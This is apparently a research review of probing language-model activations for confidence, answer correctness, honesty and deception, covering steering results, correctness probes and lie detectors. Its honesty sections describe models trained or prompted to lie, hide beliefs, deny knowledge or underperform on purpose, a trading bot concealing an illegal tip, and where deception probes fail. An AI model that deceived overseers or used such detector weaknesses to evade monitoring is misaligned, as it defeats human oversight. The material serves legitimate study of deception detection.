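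Steering towards high confidence in the middle of the reasoning shortened what followed by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering towards low confidence lengthened it by about 2,500. Accuracy changed little at the steering strengths the researchers selected. In one example, a model had proposed 107 and then expressed doubt about it, but when steered towards high confidence it wrote that it would "go with 107" and stopped. So these models' confidence axis affects both how sure they sound and how long they keep checking. Cheng and colleagues caution that confidence probably has several parts that no single direction captures, and that the models may not normally use this axis as strongly as steering does.

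*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) built its steering vectors from short answers that contained no hedging words, so an axis for stated confidence doesn't depend on hedged wording. Where researchers read the axis may also matter. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the question's last token predicted that decision with an AUROC of at most 0.68. A probe immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, reached 0.94. If other models work similarly, Ji and colleagues' axis misses much of the confidence that develops as the model answers.

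*U-Space* (2026) challenges the idea of a single axis most directly. It divides uncertainty into four categories by cause and gives each its own direction. When the researchers steered a model along the ambiguity direction as it reasoned, it lost confidence in the part of the text they had targeted. Ji and colleagues had used only factual questions and had suggested studying other causes of doubt, such as vague questions and controversial topics. Their axis could be one of several, or a component that several kinds of doubt share. Steering each kind of doubt along the others' directions, with side effects held equal, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

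## Axes that predict whether an answer is correct

A model can sound certain and still be wrong, so an axis for expressed uncertainty detects errors only indirectly. Correctness probes are trained on labels for whether the model's own answers are right or wrong, and what they can detect depends on when they read the activation.

### Before the model answers

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activation at the last token of each question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, they computed the difference between the mean activation for questions a model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it answered incorrectly. They then tested the resulting axis on other question sets.

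They compared the axis with the confidence each model stated as a percentage, and with a classifier that uses only the text of the question, not the tested model's activations. A separate OpenAI model turned each question into a vector, and logistic regression predicted from the vector whether the tested model would answer correctly. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six models.

| Test questions | Mistral 7B: axis | Mistral 7B: question text | Mistral 7B: stated confidence | Llama 70B: axis | Llama 70B: question text | Llama 70B: stated confidence |
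|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.625 | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.558 | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 | 0.493 | 0.617 | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.525 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

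The text classifier beat the axis on TriviaQA itself in five of the six models. A good score on held-out questions from the training dataset is therefore weak evidence that the activations hold information beyond the question's wording. But the axis beat the text classifier on new material in all six models, by 0.06 to 0.13 on birth years and by 0.07 to 0.22 on cities.

The trivia axis scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K in every model. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations predict success on these problems, but not along the trivia axis.

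Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. These questions lay further towards the "incorrect" end of the axis than questions the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the axis also captures confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as incorrect when they computed the axis, so these replies helped determine its direction. The replies may also have raised the AUROC, because they are the easiest errors to predict.

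In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of prediction on 15 types of task, including translation and summarisation. Their probe of Llama-2-7B was a small neural network, so it has no single axis. They used three automatic measures to compare each response with a reference answer or the source text, and labelled the response only if all three agreed. This excludes borderline cases, which makes the test easier.

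The probe's average accuracy was 84.3%, with 74.2% on dialogue, 76.9% on translation and 96.0% on converting numbers. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was little use, because it nearly always replied "yes". A threshold on the probability the model assigned to the query was 92.1% accurate on turning data into text but only 50.4% on translation. The probe transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on translation, it was 37.5% accurate on question answering.

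### Difficulty and topic

A probe can score well on such tests without any information about a particular answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A probe that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.81 over all 200 questions, but 0.5 within either group. Topic has the same effect if the model is better at geography than at sport.

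Before the model answers, a probe can only estimate the question's difficulty, because the activation at the end of the question is the same whichever answer the model then produces. A question can be hard for models in general or for this one in particular, and only a probe that tracks the second kind of difficulty would show that the activations reflect what this model can answer. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers about birth years included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Almost any model would do better on them than on obscure people, so an axis for fame would also predict correctness.

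The text classifier is one control for this, since it can learn which topics and phrasings go with errors. Its failure on cities is inconclusive, because it may be worse than a language model at recognising famous cities.

Using another model's activations is a better control. Ji and colleagues predicted Llama's errors from the activations of Mistral-7B instead of Llama's own. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.0% on question answering and from 89.0% to 85.4% on summarisation, and by similar amounts on dialogue and translation. The drop is small, which suggests that most of what the probe detects is not specific to Llama, though Ji and colleagues take it as a reason to use a model's own activations. The two models are similar in size and may lack many of the same facts, so some of the shared signal could still reflect what the models know. A stricter test would use only questions that one model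 answers correctly and the other doesn't.

### At the answer

Once the model has answered, a probe can also use information about the answer itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-form answers on ten datasets, and excluded refusals. They fitted linear probes at several positions, including the "exact answer" tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Another language model located these tokens. Their baseline was the lowest logit (the raw score that the model converts into a token's probability) among the answer's tokens. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia, sentences with ambiguous pronouns (Winobias) and mathematics.

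| Method | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: pronouns | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

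The probe at the exact answer did best on all three sets. The probe at the end of the question beat guessing by about half as much on mathematics and by 70% to 80% as much on the other two sets. Much of the score at the answer could therefore come from the difficulty of the question.

Probes trained on one dataset usually had an AUROC above 0.5 on others, but they rarely beat the logit baseline except when the datasets involved similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one. Their measure counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, which made transfer look better by giving credit to probes that ranked answers in reverse.

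They also asked each trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Scattered guessing therefore seems much easier to detect from activations at the answer than a consistent mistake.

### Choosing among answers to one question

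Comparing answers to the same question controls for topic and difficulty, which are the same for every answer. Orgad and colleagues had their probe pick one of 30 answers to each question. On all three datasets, its picks were more accurate than the model's default answer, a random pick or a majority vote.

The gains reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one. Part of the gain on that group comes from how it was defined, since a majority vote fails on every question in it. The improvement across all questions is better evidence that the activations hold information about particular answers that the model's usual choice doesn't reflect.

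Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied the same control to answers that the researchers supplied. TruthfulQA has right and wrong answers to each question, and probes at the last token distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. Strictly, this tests whether the model's activations reflect the truth of an answer it reads.

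Cho and colleagues used partial least squares to count how many dimensions the signal needs. This method finds a series of directions whose scores vary most closely with the labels. Performance peaked with two to eight directions in every model and then fell. In GPT-2, for example, the AUROC was 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. With a fixed number of labelled answers, extra directions mostly fit noise, so the best number of directions also depends on the amount of data.

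The first of these directions is the difference between the means of the right and wrong answers, computed after putting every entry of the activation on the same scale. Alone, it came within 0.07 of the best AUROC in all 11 models, so the other dimensions add little. Within these few dimensions, classifying an answer by whether it is closer to the mean of the right answers or the wrong ones worked about as well as a trained probe.

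The probes' advantage over the models' own output depended on the questions. Cho and colleagues asked each model whether an answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". On TruthfulQA, this probability had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64 across four models, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the probes. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, about which models can be confidently wrong. On three more ordinary datasets, Qwen2-7B's own output scored 0.93 to 0.95, and the distance to the two means 0.91 to 0.97.

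*Correctness Is a Direction* selects answers with an even simpler method that doesn't require training a classifier. For each of 50 questions, it subtracts the average activation after the wrong answers from the activation after the right one, then averages these differences to get an axis. It then picks the candidate answer whose activation has the largest dot product with this axis.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, this raised accuracy from 41% to 61% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 46% to 59% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of five models rose from 29–40% to 72–81%. Logistic regression trained on the same examples was within about two points. The baseline scored each option separately, by the average log-probability of its words. The models therefore could not compare the options, so the baseline may understate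 how well they can choose.

The wrong answers are essential to the method. When the researchers subtracted the activation after an empty answer instead of a wrong one, the resulting axis mostly detected whether an answer was present, and accuracy in the Qwen model was 35%, below the baseline.

Right and wrong answers to the same question can still differ in how they are written. If the false answers in TruthfulQA tend to be sweeping and the true ones cautious, an axis for caution would separate them. Cho and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and that their probes still worked on paraphrases. But a paraphrase can be as cautious or sweeping as the original.

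An axis that works on supplied answers may not work on answers a model writes itself. *Correctness Is a Direction* used its science axis to choose among five answers that a model had generated for each TriviaQA question. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Orgad and colleagues' probe may have succeeded because it was trained on the model's own answers to the same kind of question and read the exact answer tokens.

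### During written reasoning

A probe can also read a reasoning model's activations partway through the written solution, early enough to stop the model or restart it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that probes can predict whether an intermediate answer is correct. Using such a probe to decide when to stop reasoning saved a significant number of tokens, because the models often kept rechecking answers that were already right. The researchers conclude that the models underuse information in their own activations.

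Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested which errors a probe for correctness misses. They gave about 36,000 hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and collected 144,000 solutions from each model. Their probe is a small transformer that uses the activations at successive steps of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right.

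On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the written text, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after the researchers removed the part of its score that could be predicted from five variables, including problem difficulty, length and answer form. Some of the probe's signal is therefore separate from these variables, but text features alone can achieve most of its performance.

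To classify the failures, they restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They called a point recoverable if the success rate there, or at any later point they checked, was above 10%. The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be correct.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
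|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Unrecoverable after a particular step | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49% | 47% |

The probe therefore missed most of the errors that continuing from the end of the solution would not fix. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss solutions spoiled by a particular step than recoverable ones, after controls for length, difficulty, the answer's position and the initial chance of success. In the smaller model the difference was 3.7 points.

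This pattern depends on how the researchers trained the probe. A second probe, trained on success rates after restarting, used activations from the same layers but gave recoverable failures the higher scores. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

Neither model's activations helped much in finding the step where a solution went wrong. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through. The labels for these steps are noisy because they are based on few restarts, and for about half of the solutions, the activation recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. A better probe might therefore still find the step.

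### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' score is a position along an axis, and a score of 3 says nothing about the chance that the answer is right until someone compares scores with results. Cho and colleagues convert the distances to their two means into a number between 0 and 1:

e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)),

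where d₁ is the distance to the mean of the right answers and d₂ the distance to the mean of the wrong ones. If the distances are 1 and 2, the result is 0.73. Doubling every activation would double the distances and give 0.88, although the ranking of the answers would be the same. So this number isn't a probability either.

A probe is calibrated if, among answers that it gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right. Fitting a logistic regression to the probe's scores on labelled answers usually improves calibration. The probe may still be miscalibrated on other material, because the same score can correspond to a different success rate when the questions are harder.

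A well-calibrated probe can still fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a probe that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it gives every wrong answer an 80% chance of being right. Subhnil and colleagues' probe has a milder version of this problem. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points on average in the two models, but for two of the three kinds of solution, it missed most of the wrong ones because right solutions were in the majority.

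Differences in calibration also affect comparisons between a probe and the model's own answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined cases where the two disagree, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models. They trained linear probes on pairs of questions and answers, and compared their accuracy with that of the answers to which the model gave the higher probability. These are the results for GPT-J:

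| Method | BoolQ (yes-no questions) | SciQ (science questions) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

If the model represented the truth but output something else, the probe should often be confidently right where the model is confidently wrong. This was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, when the probe and the model disagreed, one of them was usually uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, which is why averaging them could help.

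A calibrated probe can answer more questions correctly than the model without strong evidence about any single answer. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 100 yes-no questions but right on only 45, and a probe always picks the opposite answer with 55% confidence. The probe gets 55 right, ten more than the model, but it is close to guessing on every question. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration of this kind.

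The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK. The probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ.

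## Axes for honesty, deception and other behaviours

The answer key used to label correctness can't label honesty, because the same wrong answer can be a mistake, a lie or something the model was asked to say. Researchers therefore have to create the contrast themselves, either by instructing the model to behave in two different ways or by letting it respond freely and sorting the responses by what it did.

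For some properties, the contrast is in the text itself, as with the positive and negative Yelp reviews in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. For refusal, researchers group requests by whether the model refuses or answers them. But most refused requests are harmful, so the axis could represent harmfulness instead of the decision to refuse. Including harmful requests that the model answers would help to separate the two.

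Honesty contrasts have a similar problem, because an instruction to lie and a false statement usually occur together.

| Instruction | The model's statement is true | The model's statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | Honest answer | Mistake |
| Lie | Disobeyed instruction | Lie on request |

A training set that contains only honest answers and lies told on request has the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu studied, so the axis could detect either the instruction to lie or the falsehood. A probe that detects only the instruction would miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

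### Telling a model to lie

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues steered models along axes for attributes such as honesty. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues built such an axis in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) from 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was designed to produce a truthful statement and the other an untruthful one. They used the first principal component of the differences in activations as the axis and steered layers 10 to 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along it. In simulated conversations where the model acted as a salesperson, steering improved the trade-off between honesty and success at the task.

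Their other experiments show how much lying on request depends on the instruction. When they prompted the model with "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", its intermediate layers already favoured answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. Around layers 11 and 12, these positions attended to words like "lie", and blocking that attention disrupted the lying. Zeroing the outputs of 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary errors. But a model that can't use the word "lie" will just answer the question, so some of these heads may carry the instruction and have no role in lies told for other reasons.

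In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under an honest, a neutral or a deceptive system prompt. The deceptive prompt, which told the model to assess each statement incorrectly, reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. Mistral 7B's accuracy stayed at 92%, so it mostly did not follow the instruction.

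The researchers then probed the Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at the last token before the verdict, and could predict the verdict under all three prompts. They suggest that the models preserve the facts and that later layers select the opposite word. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. When a model follows the deceptive prompt, its verdict is the opposite of the truth, so a probe could succeed by detecting either the truth of the statement or the model's upcoming verdict. Testing a probe trained on the honest prompt under the deceptive one would show which it detects, because its labels would stay correct if it detects truth but match the model's false verdicts if it detects the verdict.

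Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, few of them active at once. The average features in the Llama model differed sharply between the honest and deceptive prompts, mainly around layers 10 to 15, and much less between the honest and neutral ones. These averages cover both true and false statements, so the truth of individual statements should largely cancel out, leaving mostly the effect of the prompt. A detector based on these features might therefore also flag a correct verdict that the model gave despite the deceptive prompt.

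### A deception probe and its threshold

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe for deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and re-implements the method. Each training example has a system prompt that encourages honesty or deception, followed by a factual sentence with its last five words removed. The probe is trained on the last five remaining tokens. Most of the sentences are cut off before they become true or false, so the contrast comes from the prompt, and the training data contain few if any complete lies. A reply's score is the average of the probe's outputs over all the reply's tokens.

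The tests used Llama 3.3 70B and included role-play and an insider-trading simulation, in which a trading bot acts on an illegal tip and must then report to its manager. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive role-play replies.

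The code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the harmless replies, although the probe classifies whole replies by their average token score. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and five have two tokens each, all scoring 1. Only 10 of the 9,510 tokens score 1, so a threshold just above 0 flags about 0.1% of tokens but 5% of replies. A threshold that is too low also flags more deceptive replies, which makes the probe look better than it is. The mistake does not affect the axis or its AUROC.

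### Asking the model about its own statements

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Anthropic, compares probes with simpler methods on Claude models in five settings. In one, the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to intend harm. In another, the researchers had trained the model to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them. Unlike *The MASK Benchmark*, the study counts any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, even if the user asked for a wrong answer.

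Showing the model a transcript of its own reply and asking it to rate the chance that it contained a false statement gave an average AUROC of 0.82. This rose to 0.88 after training the model on general examples of honesty and adding a prompt that encourages honesty. However, the researchers had trained some of these models to lie but not to defend their lies in a separate conversation. A model that lied consistently could also mislabel its own transcripts.

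There is no matching average for truth probes, because Wang and colleagues dropped them after poor early results. They trained a probe on simple pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, tested it on role-play, and got an AUROC of 0.696 in Claude Haiku 3.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 for the same kind of transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. Wang and colleagues raised their best result to 0.816 by reading only the last token and trying many settings. That score isn't directly comparable to the 0.82 for self-classification, because it comes from one dataset and the most favourable settings. The probes also generalised poorly to lies by a model trained to hide a goal.

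Steering the model towards honesty before asking it to classify transcripts gave an average AUROC of only 0.54. This is a weak test of steering, because the researchers computed the honesty axis from a single pair of texts. They write that probing and steering have already helped with alignment audits of frontier models, and that honesty may be harder to probe or steer than other properties.

### False answers that may not be deceptive

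An evaluation also needs correct labels for which replies are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

A model can mislead someone without trying to deceive them. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, it has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. Its owner could test this by acting sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour. Researchers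 can similarly vary what the other party in a conversation seems to believe and see whether the model's replies change.

Role-play causes a second ambiguity. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false reassurance that MASK would count as dishonest, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as in a novel. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character. When asked who had most likely written the prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. A model that treats a prompt as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone.

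This also matters for probes of whether a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Simply contrasting test prompts like these with ordinary requests would also contrast fiction with everyday work, so the axis could detect either evaluation awareness or fiction.

A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. Gemini's statement "I am Qwen" may therefore be a sincere error, even though the model gives its real name in other contexts.

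A deliberately wrong answer may not be meant to deceive. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses from a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon and demanded a single-letter answer. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Labelling replies by the letter alone would count this as deception. For a similar set of replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. The second model's judgement differed from the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some supposed lies may be correct answers.

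### Prompted and trained lying

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to produce lies where there is better evidence that the model knows the truth. They trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. One version reasons in writing that the user is female, uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept a lie only if the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the behaviour carried over to new tasks. For example, models trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new ones.

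For comparison, they built a test of prompted lying from trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They evaluated four detectors:

- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, trained anew for each model
- a new probe that reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie in the last message?"
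- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions
- a separate language model that reads the conversation and the written reasoning, but not the system prompt

The new probe's training data include models that lie and then either confess or deny it. Honest models also deny lying, so the probe can't determine from the answer "no" alone whether the model lied.

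All four detectors identified prompted lies more accurately in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlations between their accuracy and an index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Individual models follow the trend only loosely. In Gemma 4 31B, for example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.95 and the new probe 0.68. Part of the trend for the language-model judge probably comes from whether it has reasoning to read, because its four lowest scores were on Llama and Gemma models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

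The detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on trained lies. The table gives AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
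| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.82, but the researchers had chosen lies that were visible in the reasoning it reads. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest replies equally well. The new probe's advantage in accuracy comes from its threshold. The researchers had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and the older probe's threshold worked poorly on the new material. A better threshold would help, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would still make many errors.

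Training is not the only reason for the drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave the system prompts describing the secret about the user's gender to a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie about it. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did no better on these prompted lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. It seems to fail on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it.

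This test also helps distinguish probes that detect a lie from probes that detect an instruction to lie. The model saw the same system prompt when it lied about the user's gender and when it honestly answered other questions, such as the user's age. A probe that detects only the presence of an instruction to lie would score both kinds of reply the same. That may be why the older probe did badly here, since the contrasting examples it was trained on differed almost only in the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so it must use something that differs between the lies and the honest answers. This could be the lie itself, or whether the instruction to deny applies to the question.

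The new probe did much worse when the secret was trained into the model and the prompt contained no instruction. Cooney and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning. The training may have changed how the model represents its own lies, or the probe may depend on an instruction being present, and the results fit either explanation. All 13 models learned from examples that a prompted model had written, so lies that arise in other ways during training could be easier or harder to detect.

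### Misleading statements that are true

A lie detector can also miss deception when the deceptive statement is true. In a well-known American court case, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but hid that he had also had a personal account. Berger (2026) tested whether truth probes flag such replies in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

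Berger wrote an honest, a false and a misleading but true reply to each of 97 questions. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading reply is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The probes were trained on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, presented either alone or as replies to a question. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of reply as false.

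| Model | Training text | False replies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions and replies | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Questions and replies | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Questions and replies | 80% | 64% | 5% |

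The probes trained on single statements flagged far fewer misleading replies than false ones, as Berger expected. But they flagged misleading replies two to three times as often as honest ones, and a probe that detected only truth should flag the two about equally rarely. The probes must partly detect something other than truth that misleading replies share with false statements.

Adding the question helped in all three models. Berger suggests that these probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. They may also react to replies that don't answer the question, as with the predators and the hippo. True but harmlessly irrelevant replies would be a good control. The models did not choose these replies or see an instruction to deceive before them, so the experiment tests how the probes respond to misleading text, not whether they detect a model trying to mislead. In a separate experiment,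 Berger told the models to mislead without lying and gave them two examples. Gemma then chose the misleading reply to 74 of the 97 questions, Llama to 67 and Mistral to 22.

Berger proposes probing for the model's representation of what its listener believes, and comparing this with what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which the researcher asks the model follow-up questions and checks the answers with a detector for known falsehoods. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he personally had ever had a Swiss account, Bronston would have had to admit it, refuse to answer or lie.

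## Whether a truth axis shows what a model believes

Because lying depends on the speaker's beliefs, a truth probe can detect lies only if it tracks what the model believes. The usual argument that it does makes two inferences that can fail. It infers from the separation of true and false statements along an axis that the model represents truth along that axis, and then that the model believes any statement at the "true" end. Even the separation may be weak evidence about the model if the probe has memorised its examples.

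### How much a probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. One task they studied was predicting each word's part of speech from its activation. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could score well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without any information about the word's role in the sentence. The control task therefore assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and uses that label wherever the word occurs. Apart from identifying the word, the activations should contain no information about these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

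Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 75% on the control has a selectivity of 20 points. A probe that scores 93% on the real task and 55% on the control has a selectivity of 38 points, so its accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the model. In predicting parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. For statements about cities, a control task could give each country a random label, so that every sentence ending in "France" counts as true and every sentence ending in "Peru" counts as false.

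Later work questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the task unnaturally easy to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The prompted model probably learned the random labels itself, so the control no longer measured the probe alone.

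A control can also test a specific rival explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that activations from early in a written solution were more likely to lead to a correct answer, so their probes might have detected only position. To check, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen, so they detected more than position. A similar control could test whether a truth probe detects only how widely a statement is believed, by shuffling labels among statements that equally many people believe. But in the usual datasets, people who know the subject accept all the true statements and none of the false ones, so equally believed statements would all have the same label and shuffling would change nothing.

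*How High Is 0.6?* measures how much the wording alone reveals in Marks and Tegmark's data. Its text classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons, so a probe's success within those sets is weak evidence about the model. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish words, the text classifier scored 0.49 and the probes 0.97, which is 94% of the possible improvement over the text classifier, (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49). The probes therefore use more than wording here. But the model's activations could hold information about many properties besides truth, and neither control tasks nor a text classifier can determine which property the probe found.

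### Why labels can't single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the need for labels limits what a supervised probe can show. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they can judge. That excludes vague claims such as "France is hexagonal" and disputed ones, such as whether a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are usually easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and commonly believed. A probe for any of these properties would fit the labels about as well as a probe for truth.

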